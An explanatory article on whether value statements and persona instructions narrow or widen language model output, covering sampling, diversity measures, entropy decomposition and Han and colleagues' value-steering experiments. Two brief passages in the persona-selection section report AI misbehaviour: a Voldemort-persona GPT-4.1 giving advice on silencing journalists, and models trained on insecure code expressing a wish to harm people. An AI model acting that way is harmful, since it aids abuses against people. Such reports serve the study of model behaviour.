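# How value and persona instructions affect the diversity of language model output

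## What is being asked and how diversity is measured

Value and persona instructions tell a language model, in its prompt, what to prioritise or who to be. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Developers who build on one often open the prompt with an instruction such as "put safety first", "favour long-term customers" or "you are a patient tutor". They do this to change what the model writes, but the instruction may also change how much the answers vary. A model told to value security, or to be a 50-year-old accountant, might give fewer different answers than it otherwise would, or complete a task in fewer different ways.

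That possibility matters to people who write prompts for brainstorming, to researchers who use models in place of survey respondents, and to firms whose agents (models that take actions as well as write) compete in one market. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical hiring example. Two firms use AI to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. If both screeners concentrate on CVs, 69% of each firm's recruits are highly productive. If one reads CVs and the other reads letters, the figure is 73%, because they no longer make the same mistakes.

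### How a model arrives at an answer

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, about 3.5 English characters for the Claude models according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw the next token at random, and adds that token to the text. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs.

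Temperature, written T, controls how random the draw is. The software divides each score s by T before turning it into a probability:

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between scores, and raising it narrows them. In a three-word example from Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG*, the probability of the most likely word falls from 86.7% at T = 0.5 to 66.5% at T = 1 and 50.6% at T = 2, while that of the least likely word rises from 1.6% to 9.0% to 18.6%. The words stay ranked in the same order. Temperature therefore changes the spread of the outputs (how evenly they share the probability) but not their range (the set that can occur). Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, reduce the range by discarding unlikely tokens before the draw.

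Replies can differ in wording but express the same idea. In a demonstration in the University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026), a model was asked three times at each of several temperatures to suggest an unconventional name for a cat. All six replies at 0.2 and 0.7 were versions of "Sir Whiskerflame". Experimenters also cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026.

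### The instructions and the comparison

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message, for example "You are the help desk of a public library. Reply in plain English." The term refers to the position of the text, whatever its content, so a developer can put value statements and persona instructions in either the system prompt or the user's message.

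A value statement tells the model what to prioritise. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim et al., 2026) used statements such as "You value Stimulation", followed by a short definition of the value. A persona instruction, such as "You are a 52-year-old nurse from Ohio", tells the model to act as a person, role or character.

Researchers can test whether an instruction narrows a model's output by collecting many answers with the instruction and many without it, keeping the model and task fixed, and computing the same diversity score for both sets. The instruction has narrowed the output if the answers given with it score lower than those given without it (the no-instruction baseline). Han and colleagues gathered answers in this way, with an empty system prompt for one set and a value-targeting one for the other. They drew the value prompts from 500 different wordings, which makes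 it less likely that a quirk of one phrasing explains the result.

Runs with and without a value or persona instruction have to match in everything else, including the temperature, the number of answers and any incidental wording. Incidental wording can have a large effect. Ballestero and colleagues asked models bare questions such as "name any city in the world", then repeated them with a request to think thoroughly. Two runs of the same model agreed 57% of the time on the bare questions and 45% with the added request, which concerned neither values nor roles. So a change that follows a value statement may have little to do with the value.

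### Three things that studies call diversity

Within-instruction diversity is how much repeated outputs differ when the instruction stays the same. Between-instruction diversity is how much outputs differ when the instruction changes. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that a model with no persona names Paris half the time and Tokyo half the time. Suppose also that it always names Paris when told to be French and always names Tokyo when told to be Japanese. Each persona has then removed all the variety from its own answers, yet the pooled answers of the two personas are exactly as varied as the baseline. A researcher who tests one persona will report a total collapse and a researcher who pools them will report no change, and both will be right. (Entropy, defined below, splits exactly into a within-instruction part and a between-instruction part.)

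Similarly, pooling answers from different models can hide how little each model's answers vary. Ballestero and colleagues asked sixteen models available in 2025 twelve open questions, fifty times each. Two runs of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time on average, compared with 36% across all pairs of models. The 58% figure is the relevant one for someone who uses a single model.

Similarity to human variety is a separate measure from diversity, and it requires a sample of people. A model that named a different small village each time it was asked for a city would be extremely diverse but unlike the public. In the same experiment, American participants who were asked to name a city answered Paris 14% of the time, New York 11% and London 6%. The models' pooled answers were Tokyo 45% of the time and Paris 39%. Across all twelve questions, pairs of participants gave the same answer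 14% of the time.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, measure this closeness with MAUVE, a score between 0 and 1. The score falls when the model fails to produce kinds of text that people write, and it also falls when the model produces kinds that people rarely write. Their account of human dialogue is a mixture over speakers. Given a context c, first draw a speaker z who might plausibly be talking, then draw an utterance u from that speaker:

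p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

On this account, a persona instruction is supposed to narrow the set of speakers. But as Kang and colleagues point out, a few demographic traits leave most of a person unspecified. Thousands of quite different people fit "a 52-year-old nurse from Ohio", and a faithful simulation would keep the variety among them instead of giving them all much the same stereotyped voice.

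### Options considered and answers given

All three kinds of diversity concern outputs. People who worry about narrowing often care about which options figured in the model's processing before it settled on one, and outputs are only indirect evidence of that. When Ballestero and colleagues asked fourteen of their models to list a hundred cities, thirteen of them averaged more than 98 valid names. The models had plenty of cities available and still mostly answered Tokyo or Paris. Varied answers don't show that a model weighed alternatives either, since a high temperature can produce them without any weighing.

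Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, which gives a closer but unreliable view of how they reach their answers. When models in another part of the experiment had to avoid matching another model's answer, reasoning about obscure choices and similar strategies became 68 percentage points more common, but agreement between runs fell by only 31 points. Researchers may also have no reasoning to read. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before answering, but the interface leaves that text out by default, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

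### Measures of diversity

*A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) found more than 40 measures, under more than 60 names, in 167 papers. Five of these measures need defining here. As an example for all five, suppose that ten answers to "name a city" include Paris seven times, Tokyo twice and Lima once. Let N be the number of answers, m_r the number of times answer r occurs, and p_r = m_r / N its share.

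| Measure | Formula | Result for the ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −Σ p_r log₂ p_r | 1.16 bits |
| Distinct-n | different n-grams ÷ all n-grams | 0.30 for single words |
| Embedding variance | (1/N) Σ ‖e_i − ē‖² | 0.46, if the three cities' vectors are at right angles |
| Agreement rate | Σ (m_r / N) × (m_r − 1) / (N − 1) | 0.49 |
| Effective number of answers | 1 / Σ p_r² | 1.85 |

**Entropy** measures how spread out the answers are. It is zero when one answer is certain, and for three possible answers it peaks at 1.58 bits, when all three are equally common. For the ten cities, the terms are 0.36 for Paris, 0.46 for Tokyo and 0.33 for Lima, which add up to about 1.2 bits. The main weakness of entropy is that someone has to decide what counts as the same answer. Entropy computed over exact wording counts every paraphrase as a new answer. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) avoids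 this by using semantic entropy, which is computed over groups of answers that imply one another. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), the correlation between semantic entropy and measures of surface wording varied on three datasets, so one is a poor substitute for the other. Small samples also tend to understate entropy because they miss rare answers.

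**Distinct-n** is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) divided by the total number of n-grams. The city answers contain three different words out of ten, so their distinct-1 score is 0.3. A hundred answers in the same proportions would score 0.03, although the model behaves no differently. This dependence on the amount of text is the measure's main weakness. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses a corrected version, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), which divides the number of different n-grams by V(1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T), the number expected from T random draws from a vocabulary of V items.

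Correcting distinct-n for length can erase a difference in measured diversity. Han and colleagues compared two sets of answers, both produced by adjusting a model's internal activity. One set used directions taken from unprompted answers, and the other used directions taken from value-prompted answers. For two-word runs, uncorrected distinct-n was 0.362 for the unprompted direction and 0.342 for the prompted one. After the length correction both were 0.298, though entropy was still higher for the unprompted direction.

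**Embedding variance** is meant to measure variety of meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a vector e_i, placing similar texts close together, and the variance is the average squared distance of these vectors from their mean ē. When all the vectors have length one, the variance equals the average cosine distance between pairs of answers, which many papers report, multiplied by (N − 1)/N. An embedding model may place "Sign the contract" and "do not sign the contract" close together because they share a topic and most of their words, although they recommend opposite actions. The score also has no natural unit. Han and colleagues report 0.563 against 0.549 in the comparison just described, and a reader cannot tell from these numbers alone whether the gap is large. Researchers therefore test such measures on texts whose diversity they already know. According to *Measuring Data Diversity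 with Embeddings* (2026), some raise the temperature to vary the diversity, and others ask crowd workers for more varied or less varied sets.

The **agreement rate** is the probability that two different answers picked at random from the set are the same. Among the ten cities, 44 of the 90 ordered pairs match, 42 of them Paris with Paris and two Tokyo with Tokyo. A higher rate means less diversity. The rate is easy to interpret, and groups of different sizes can be compared fairly because no answer is paired with itself. However, common answers dominate it. Replacing the two Tokyos and the Lima with three different cities would lower the rate only from 0.49 to 0.47, but would raise entropy from 1.16 to 1.36 bits. The rate also suits short answers better than essays, which almost never match exactly. Even for single words, Ballestero and colleagues had to merge spellings and synonyms first.

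The **effective number of answers** is the number of equally common answers that would give the same concentration. For the ten cities, it is slightly less than two. Researchers also calculate an effective number by raising 2 to the power of the entropy, which gives 2.23 here. The Vendi score in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) is also based on entropy, but it is calculated from a table of similarities between outputs, so two near-duplicates count as little more than one. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler measure, which groups equivalent answers and divides the number of groups by the number of samples. The cities would score 0.3 on this measure, which, like distinct-n, tends to fall as the sample grows.

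### The Schwartz values

Several experiments on value statements take their list of values from a scheme in psychology. Schwartz (2022) arranges ten basic values in a circle, where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. One axis runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). The tenth value, hedonism, belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz notes that people can pursue opposed values, but through different acts and at different times.

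The scheme describes people, but experimenters can use its values in prompts without assuming that a model holds values. Its short definitions and known opposites help to separate two hypotheses. One is that stating any value narrows the output, perhaps because the model keeps returning to the words of the instruction. The other is that the direction of the effect depends on the value's content, with stimulation widening the answers and conformity narrowing them. Experimenters can tell these apart by testing both ends of an axis, but not by testing security alone.

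## What probability and training lead us to expect

Information theory does not guarantee that an added instruction will narrow a model's output, even if it rules out some answers. Learning a fact never raises entropy on average, but that theorem compares the average entropy of answers under each instruction with the entropy of answers pooled across all the instructions. To tell whether a value statement narrowed a model's output, we need to compare that output with what the model produces without the instruction.

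### The entropy identity

Let Y be the output and P the instruction, with each instruction p taking up a fixed share w(p) of the runs. Then

H(Y) = H(Y|P) + I(Y;P)

H(Y) is the entropy of all the outputs pooled. H(Y|P) is the average entropy within a single instruction, Σ w(p) H(Y|P = p), so it measures within-instruction diversity. The mutual information, I(Y;P), is the average number of bits the instruction reveals about the output, so it measures between-instruction diversity. It is zero if every instruction produces the same mix of answers, and it grows as the mixes diverge. For the French and Japanese personas in the previous section, who always named Paris and Tokyo respectively, H(Y) is 1 bit, H(Y|P) is 0 bits and I(Y;P) is 1 bit.

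Mutual information cannot be negative, so H(Y|P) cannot exceed H(Y). This argument from conditioning (restricting attention to cases where some fact holds) has two limits.

A single fact can increase uncertainty, even though new information never increases it on average. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Inference* gives a medical example. A person with no known family history has a 0.05% chance of carrying the gene for Huntington's disease, which is an entropy of 0.006 bits. After a positive result on an imperfect test, the chance rises to 2.4% and the entropy to 0.16 bits. Averaged over positive and negative results, the entropy still falls, to 0.003 bits, because nearly everyone tests negative.

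The more important limit here is that H(Y) is the entropy of a mixture over instructions, and a model's no-instruction baseline need not be that mixture. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the identity to text added to a prompt. It adds clarifications such as "This country refers to the US" to ambiguous questions such as "Who is the president of this country?", then splits the total entropy into the two terms. The split is exact because the total is the entropy of the answer distribution averaged over the clarified prompts, not of the model's answers to the bare question. A bare prompt has its own distribution of answers, and the identity doesn't require that distribution to match an average over personas such as nurses, soldiers and accountants. It also isn't clear which personas such an average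 should include, or how to weight them.

Models do not reliably follow this kind of averaging even when the weights are well defined. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event, and separately for the probabilities of the hidden cases behind it and of the event in each case. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the weighted averages of their separate answers by a mean of no more than two percentage points. The gaps for Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were larger, equivalent to roughly 7 to 9 points for a probability near 50%, and persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

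That test concerns the probabilities that models state, which can differ greatly from how often they give each answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 70% and 30%.

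### Three worked cases

Suppose that a model with no instruction gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05.

| Prompt | A | B | C | Possible answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.57 bits |
| "Do not answer A" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 bit |
| "Try unusual answers" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3 | 1.57 bits |
| Three personas, pooled | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3 | 1.58 bits |

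**Forbidding A** cuts the possible answers from three to two but raises the entropy from 0.57 bits to 1 bit, because B and C, which were equally likely before, now share all the probability. This is exact conditioning, and the theorem still holds because it concerns the average over both groups, "A" and "not A". If the original answers are sorted this way, 90% fall in the first group, which has zero entropy, and 10% fall in the second, which has 1 bit. The average is 0.1 bits, well below the original 0.57. Entropy rises here because the instruction always puts the model in the rarer, more uncertain group.

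When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When they added "Do not pick 42", it returned 37 in 52% of calls. The agreement rate therefore fell from at least 0.61 (0.78 squared) to at most 0.50, even if all the remaining answers in the second case were the same number. We can't tell from these figures how entropy changed, because it also depends on how the less common numbers were distributed.

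Asking for unusual answers should leave the range of possible answers unchanged and make their probabilities more even, but it is uncertain whether a real model would respond this way. Jang and colleagues tried seven revised prompts to make GPT-4o match target distributions, including some that described its bias or guided it through a sampling procedure. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, the average error was 0.52 with the plain request and 0.43 with the best revision. In a related test, reversing the target from 70/30 to 30/70 changed the model's single answer from A to B, which shows that an instruction can strongly affect what a model answers without making its answers more or less varied.

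**Three equally used personas** that each always give the same answer, with no two sharing one, have no diversity within a persona (H(Y|P) = 0) and 1.58 bits across the set (I(Y;P) = 1.58). Compared with the baseline, within-instruction diversity falls by 0.57 bits and pooled diversity rises by about 1 bit. The rise depends on how many users choose each persona. If nine users in ten chose the persona that answers A and the rest split equally between the other two, the pooled entropy would be 0.57 bits, and in that case the baseline would equal the mixture. If all three personas answered A, the pooled entropy would be zero.

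Fixed answers of this kind are common in practice. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o each survey question fifty times under each of several personas, and the model gave the same answer every time for 57% of the persona-question pairs. The personas may not be the cause, since the model also concentrated on 42 without a persona.

### Why instructions might narrow output

One reason is post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers reinforce the responses that they or their graders prefer, and graders can most easily credit an answer that visibly follows the prompt. If the prompt includes "You value security", advice to buy insurance plainly complies. Advice to leave a steady job after weighing the risks might be just as faithful to the value, but it looks like a failure to follow the prompt. Training on many such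 judgements would favour the obvious answers. Han and colleagues found lower entropy when they steered models along directions taken from value-prompted answers. The difference was small, but it is consistent with this explanation.

Rewarding answers one at a time also gives no credit for variety. If one answer earns 0.90 and another 0.89, a model maximises its average reward by always giving the first. Jang and colleagues argue that this favours collapse and suggest scoring groups of answers together instead.

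Another reason is the wording of the instruction, since a prompt that defines security in terms of safety and stability makes related words more likely. A stated value also supplies a criterion for choosing. Five holiday plans may be equally attractive until a prompt to value security favors the safest one. How much this narrows the answers depends on the value. A prompt to value stimulation could leave several plans in contention, because many holidays are exciting.

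Personas can supply a criterion in the same way. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) paired each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries with a synthetic respondent built from that person's attributes. The model's answers stayed close to what a typical person with that profile would say and relied on attributes close in meaning to the question. The paper calls this over-determination, meaning that the profile determines the synthetic answer far more strongly than the real one. If 60% of people with some profile would answer yes to a yes-or-no question, their answers have an entropy of 0.97 bits, while those of a model that always gives the typical answer have zero. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which models default to the generic answer even when the person represented holds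 an unusual view. Both papers compare personas with people. A model's answers with personas can vary much less than the answers of the people represented and still vary more than the same model's answers without personas.

### Why instructions might widen output

The main reason is that the default output is already narrow. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) compared the outputs of three model families with their publicly available training data. For a given input, the outputs had lower entropy than the training data at every model size and with every sampling method that they tried. Post-training tends to narrow output further. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so if a model's default output has an entropy of 0.1 bits, it can rise much further than it can fall.

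An instruction can also move a model away from its usual answer. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesises that personas help most on survey questions where people disagree, because the added attributes let the model depart from the answer it would otherwise give. Where nearly everyone agrees, the same departures would be noise. In both cases the answers change, but the model may settle on a new usual answer, as happened in the number task when 37 replaced 42.

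The identity helps interpret another result from Jang and colleagues, who varied the phrasing of five open-ended survey tasks from call to call on four small open models. Entropy rose by an average of 1.4 bits compared with a fixed phrasing, while changes to spacing and punctuation added almost nothing. The rise was largest where the fixed phrasing had given the narrowest answers, as we would expect from the argument about a narrow default. But the calls pooled several phrasings, so some or all of the added entropy may be I(Y;P), the part due to differences between phrasings, with each phrasing as narrow as before. A developer who uses one fixed system prompt would not get that part.

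### Prompts as selecting a character

Another view is that an instruction changes which character is speaking, rather than acting directly on the answers as the arguments so far assume. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in its first stage of training, because predicting a speech or a forum thread requires some representation of the person writing it. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose replies users normally read.

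On this view, a prompt is evidence about the speaker. Marks and colleagues describe an early way to make an assistant from a base model, which is trained only to predict text. The prompt places fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, which makes another helpful reply the most probable continuation. They also cite evidence that a direction in models' internal activity distinguishes the Assistant from other characters both before and after post-training, and that system prompts and training act on the same internal representations of traits such as sycophancy.

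*R²A* (2026) separates the choice of character from the behaviour that follows:

π(τ | x, p) = ∫ q(z | x, p) P(τ | x, z) dz

Here x is the task, p the persona instruction, z the character and τ what the model then does. The term q gives the probability that the prompt selects each character, and P describes how that character behaves. With the task and instruction fixed, the entropy identity applies again, now with characters in place of instructions:

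H(Y|p) = H(Y|Z, p) + I(Y;Z|p)

A more specific persona should reduce the last term, because it leaves less doubt about who is speaking. The other term, the average variety within a character, can rise or fall. A model with no persona instruction is already playing the Assistant, so a new persona replaces one character with another, whose answers need not be a subset of the Assistant's. A whimsical poet might give more varied answers than the Assistant, and a customs officer less varied ones. On this view, a value statement should also affect matters it doesn't cover, since a character who prizes security probably has other traits too. Marks and colleagues explain in this way why models trained to write insecure code also came to express a wish to harm people. A person who writes such code, they argue, is more likely to want to harm people.

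Researchers disagree about how freely an assistant model can change character. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training aims at a single consistent voice, so the personality behind the answers no longer depends much on the prompt. If so, different personas would produce similar answers, and I(Y;P) would be small. Marks and colleagues report an experiment that points in a similar direction. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model tends to choose and a harmful one it avoids. The message stopped just before the result. The model completed it with the outcome that led to the favoured task 88% of the time, and with the other outcome 1% of the time. The Assistant's traits had apparently affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues raise the possibility that these traits affect every character the model plays.

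Selecting a character does not determine how deep the change goes, either. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used several methods to give GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Every version introduced itself as Voldemort. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version made from examples in the prompt refused to help, while the version made from a system prompt offered advice. The system prompt's effect also varied by model, with persona depth, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaching 0.96 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.35 in Claude Haiku 4.5. An instruction could therefore change the voice of a model's answers without changing which options it chooses. In that case, a diversity score might show a large effect if it were based on wording and no effect if it were based on decisions.

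There is also reason to doubt that a prompt works as exact conditioning. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested whether a model's forecasts stay the same on average as it extends a sequence with its own samples, as exact probabilistic updating requires. Models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation mostly met this requirement over short sequences of coin flips but clearly violated it over longer ones. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how completely the choice of character explains an assistant's behaviour.

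### What only experiments can settle

We cannot predict even the direction of the effect from theory, because the same instruction can widen one model's output and narrow another's. Suppose that a value statement always leaves three answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, an entropy of 1.16 bits. The statement widens the output of a model whose default probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and narrows the output of one that chooses evenly among the three by default. Experimenters therefore have to measure the default for each model and task. We also cannot tell from theory whether a value's content matters or only its presence, but tests of opposed Schwartz values can answer that question.

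## Repeated answers under one value or persona instruction

In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Han and colleagues compared the values a model expresses unprompted with the values a prompt tells it to hold, to measure how a value statement affects the model's answers. They did most of the work on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They repeated parts of it on six other open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

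### Answers with and without a value statement

Han and colleagues selected 26,334 opening messages that bear on the Schwartz values from two public collections of real conversations with chatbots. One message was "How can I increase my salary?" The model answered each message with and without a value statement in the system prompt.

The value statements follow five templates from earlier research. One is an instruction to play a person who scores 6 out of 6 on the value. Another is a survey question about prioritising the value, with "Strongly agree" already filled in. Han and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to reword the definitions, which gave them 100 versions of each template and 500 prompts in total. They drew one prompt at random for each message.

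An appendix compares the two sets of answers directly.

| Measure | No value statement | Value statement |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | 0.439 | 0.418 |
| Distinct-3 | 0.792 | 0.759 |
| Entropy of two-word runs | 17.40 | 16.68 |
| Entropy of three-word runs | 20.17 | 19.05 |
| Embedding variance | 0.823 | 0.792 |
| Mean length | 120.2 | 119.5 |

The answers without a value statement are more varied on every measure, and the lengths are too close to explain the difference. Distinct-2 and embedding variance differ by only 4% or 5%. The entropy gap of 0.72 bits for adjacent word pairs looks larger when converted to an effective number, since it is equivalent to the answers without a value statement using about 1.6 times as many equally common pairs.

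The appendix also gives a length-corrected distinct score of 0.887 without a value statement and 0.313 with one. These scores are probably a mistake, because the two sets have nearly equal lengths and uncorrected scores, so their corrected scores should be nearly equal too. The case for narrowing is better made without them.

A more basic problem with reading these figures as within-instruction diversity is that the scores pool answers to thousands of different messages, so much of the variety they record comes from the messages. If a value statement led the model to mention "growth" in every answer about work, the pooled score would fall, even if ten answers to the same message differed from one another as much as before. Repeated answers to each message could also become nearly identical while the variety of topics kept the pooled score high.

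Pooling the value prompts also matters because it can understate the narrowing under a single prompt. By the entropy identity, the average entropy under a single prompt cannot exceed the entropy of all the prompted answers together. A developer who uses one fixed value statement should therefore expect, on average, at least as much narrowing as the table shows.

### How a value vector works

Han and colleagues then looked for the source of the difference inside the model. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, called activations, that every layer reads and adds to (3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B). A value vector is the direction in which activations differ between answers that express a value and answers that do not.

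To find that direction for achievement, say, Han and colleagues first had GPT-4o-mini sort the answers into those that express achievement and those that do not. On a sample of 300 items, its labels agreed with those of human annotators 91.5% of the time. They then averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer, averaged again over each group of answers, and subtracted:

v = (1/|E|) Σ_{r in E} ā(r) − (1/|U|) Σ_{r in U} ā(r)

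E is the group that expresses the value, U is the group that does not, and ā(r) is the average activation of answer r. Averaging over thousands of answers removes most of what is specific to any one answer. The calculation was done separately for answers written with and without a value statement, which gives a prompted vector and an unprompted vector for each of the ten values.

Adding a vector to the activations while the model writes is called steering:

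a* = a + αv

The addition takes place at one layer, for every token. The multiplier α sets its strength, and Han and colleagues set it to 4 for Qwen2.5-7B. Larger multipliers expressed the value more strongly but damaged the model's general ability, so they chose the largest one that lowered the model's score by less than five points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

Both unprompted and prompted vectors raised the score for the target value. On Schwartz's questionnaire, which has a six-point scale, the average gain across five languages was 1.74 points with unprompted vectors and 2.21 with prompted ones. When models answered in free text, scored out of ten, the gains were almost equal, at 0.98 and 1.04 respectively.

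The diversity tests used 2,973 dilemmas, which GPT-4o wrote and Han and colleagues checked by hand. In one, a team leader called Emily has to decide whether to ask Jake, who has problems at home, to work extra hours before a deadline. Without steering, the model suggested a private conversation, flexible hours, a lighter workload and perhaps a later deadline. With the unprompted benevolence vector, it first said that Emily should not ask Jake to work extra hours, then listed much the same options. The second answer was firmer, but counting word pairs is a poor way to measure how firm an answer is or how much its options have changed.

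### Separating the shared and unique parts

The two vectors for a value overlap, since both have to carry something of what the value means. To isolate the rest, Han and colleagues subtracted from each vector its projection onto the other. If u is the unprompted vector and p the prompted one, the part unique to the unprompted vector is

u_⊥ = u − ((u · p) / (p · p)) p

The part unique to the unprompted vector, u, is at right angles to the prompted vector, p. Likewise, the part unique to p is at right angles to u. The prompted part kept much more of its steering effect, raising questionnaire scores by 1.62 points on average, compared with 0.47 for the unprompted part.

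A second method finds the part that the two vectors share. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the main directions in a set of vectors, to get the shared axis, which is the one that best fits both vectors in the plane they define. The axis at right angles to it in that plane captures the contrast, with the unprompted vector towards one end and the prompted vector towards the other. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ten shared axes matched the arrangement of Schwartz's four higher-order groups with an R² of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect fit. Random directions scored 0.56, so the shared axes did better than chance, but only by 0.15.

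The diversity scores for English answers to the dilemmas were as follows.

| Vector added to Qwen2.5-7B | Distinct-2 | Length-adjusted distinct-2 | Entropy of two-word runs | Embedding variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 0.362 | 0.298 | 12.74 | 0.563 |
| Prompted | 0.342 | 0.298 | 12.19 | 0.549 |
| Part unique to unprompted | 0.402 | 0.345 | 13.13 | 0.568 |
| Part unique to prompted | 0.203 | 0.182 | 12.46 | 0.555 |

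The gaps are modest for the complete vectors. Han and colleagues also shuffled the answers into random groups 1,000 times and found that most of the observed differences were larger than chance would usually produce.

The unique parts seem to show a much stronger effect only in Qwen2.5-7B, where distinct-2 is twice as high for the unprompted part. The gap nearly disappears in the two other models for which Han and colleagues report this comparison (0.402 against 0.396 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.395 against 0.369 in Llama 3.1 8B). Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the measures disagree, because the part unique to the prompted vector has a far lower distinct-2 score than the complete prompted vector but a higher entropy. Longer answers could explain this, since distinct-n falls and entropy tends to rise as the amount of text grows.

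Han and colleagues also steered Qwen2.5-7B through individual neurons, which are units inside each layer that add a fixed direction to the activations. They sorted neurons by whether that direction lay within 30 degrees of the shared axis or of either end of the contrast axis. Steering with the neurons unique to prompted values gave slightly higher distinct-2 scores than steering with those unique to unprompted values (0.440 against 0.426). If the unprompted mechanism were the source of variety, its neurons should have scored higher.

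### Other models and settings

The difference between the complete vectors is more consistent across models. Distinct-2 was higher for unprompted vectors in all seven models, and the gap was smallest in Qwen2.5-7B, the model Han and colleagues studied most closely.

| Model | Distinct-2, unprompted / prompted | Entropy of two-word runs | Embedding variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.391 / 0.342 | 12.47 / 12.48 | 0.561 / 0.545 |
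| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.362 / 0.342 | 12.74 / 12.19 | 0.563 / 0.549 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.371 / 0.319 | 12.92 / 12.67 | 0.572 / 0.558 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.271 / 0.169 | 11.75 / 10.05 | 0.569 / 0.479 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.430 / 0.357 | 13.26 / 12.44 | 0.569 / 0.479 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.396 / 0.296 | 12.51 / 11.78 | 0.498 / 0.438 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.404 / 0.374 | 12.97 / 12.86 | 0.526 / 0.493 |

The embedding variances for Qwen3-8B and Gemma2-9B are identical to three decimal places, which may be a copying error. The pattern is less regular outside English. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave more varied Spanish answers with the prompted vectors than with the unprompted ones (distinct-2 of 0.352 versus 0.337).

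Part of the difference may come from the strength of the steering. On their project page, Han and colleagues describe a trade-off in which prompted values steer more strongly and unprompted values produce more varied text. But stronger steering towards any value might reduce variety, whatever the source of the vector. In Gemma2-9B, the prompted vectors raised English questionnaire scores by 2.11 points, while the unprompted vectors raised them by only 0.85. A fairer test would adjust the multipliers until the model expressed the value equally strongly with either vector, and then compare diversity.

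In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, temperature had a larger effect than the choice of vector. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 added about 0.28 bits to the entropy of the unprompted set, while the gap between the unprompted and prompted sets was 0.04 or 0.05 bits at each temperature. The length-adjusted distinct-2 score was slightly higher for the prompted set at two of the three temperatures.

### Value words and compliance

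Han and colleagues propose that prompted vectors narrow the wording because they favour a small set of words closely tied to the value. To test this, they multiplied each vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into token scores, which shows which tokens the vector makes more likely. For achievement, the prompted vector favoured "success", "excellence" and "goals", while the unprompted one favoured more general words such as "data", "development" and "project". The contrast is weaker for some other values, such as tradition, where "traditions" is at the top of both lists.

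The normalised entropy of these lists (entropy rescaled so that its maximum is 1) was lower for prompted vectors in each of four further models, though only barely in Gemma2-9B (0.06 against 0.07). About 11% of the top 50 favoured tokens were also among the 50 most frequent words in prompted answers, compared with 2% for unprompted answers. This supports the proposed mechanism but leaves most of the common words in the answers unexplained.

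When Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted vector from the prompted one for each of the ten values, the differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48 (0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction). They interpret the shared direction as a general tendency to comply with instructions. Adding it to the activations also raised compliance on some unrelated tasks.

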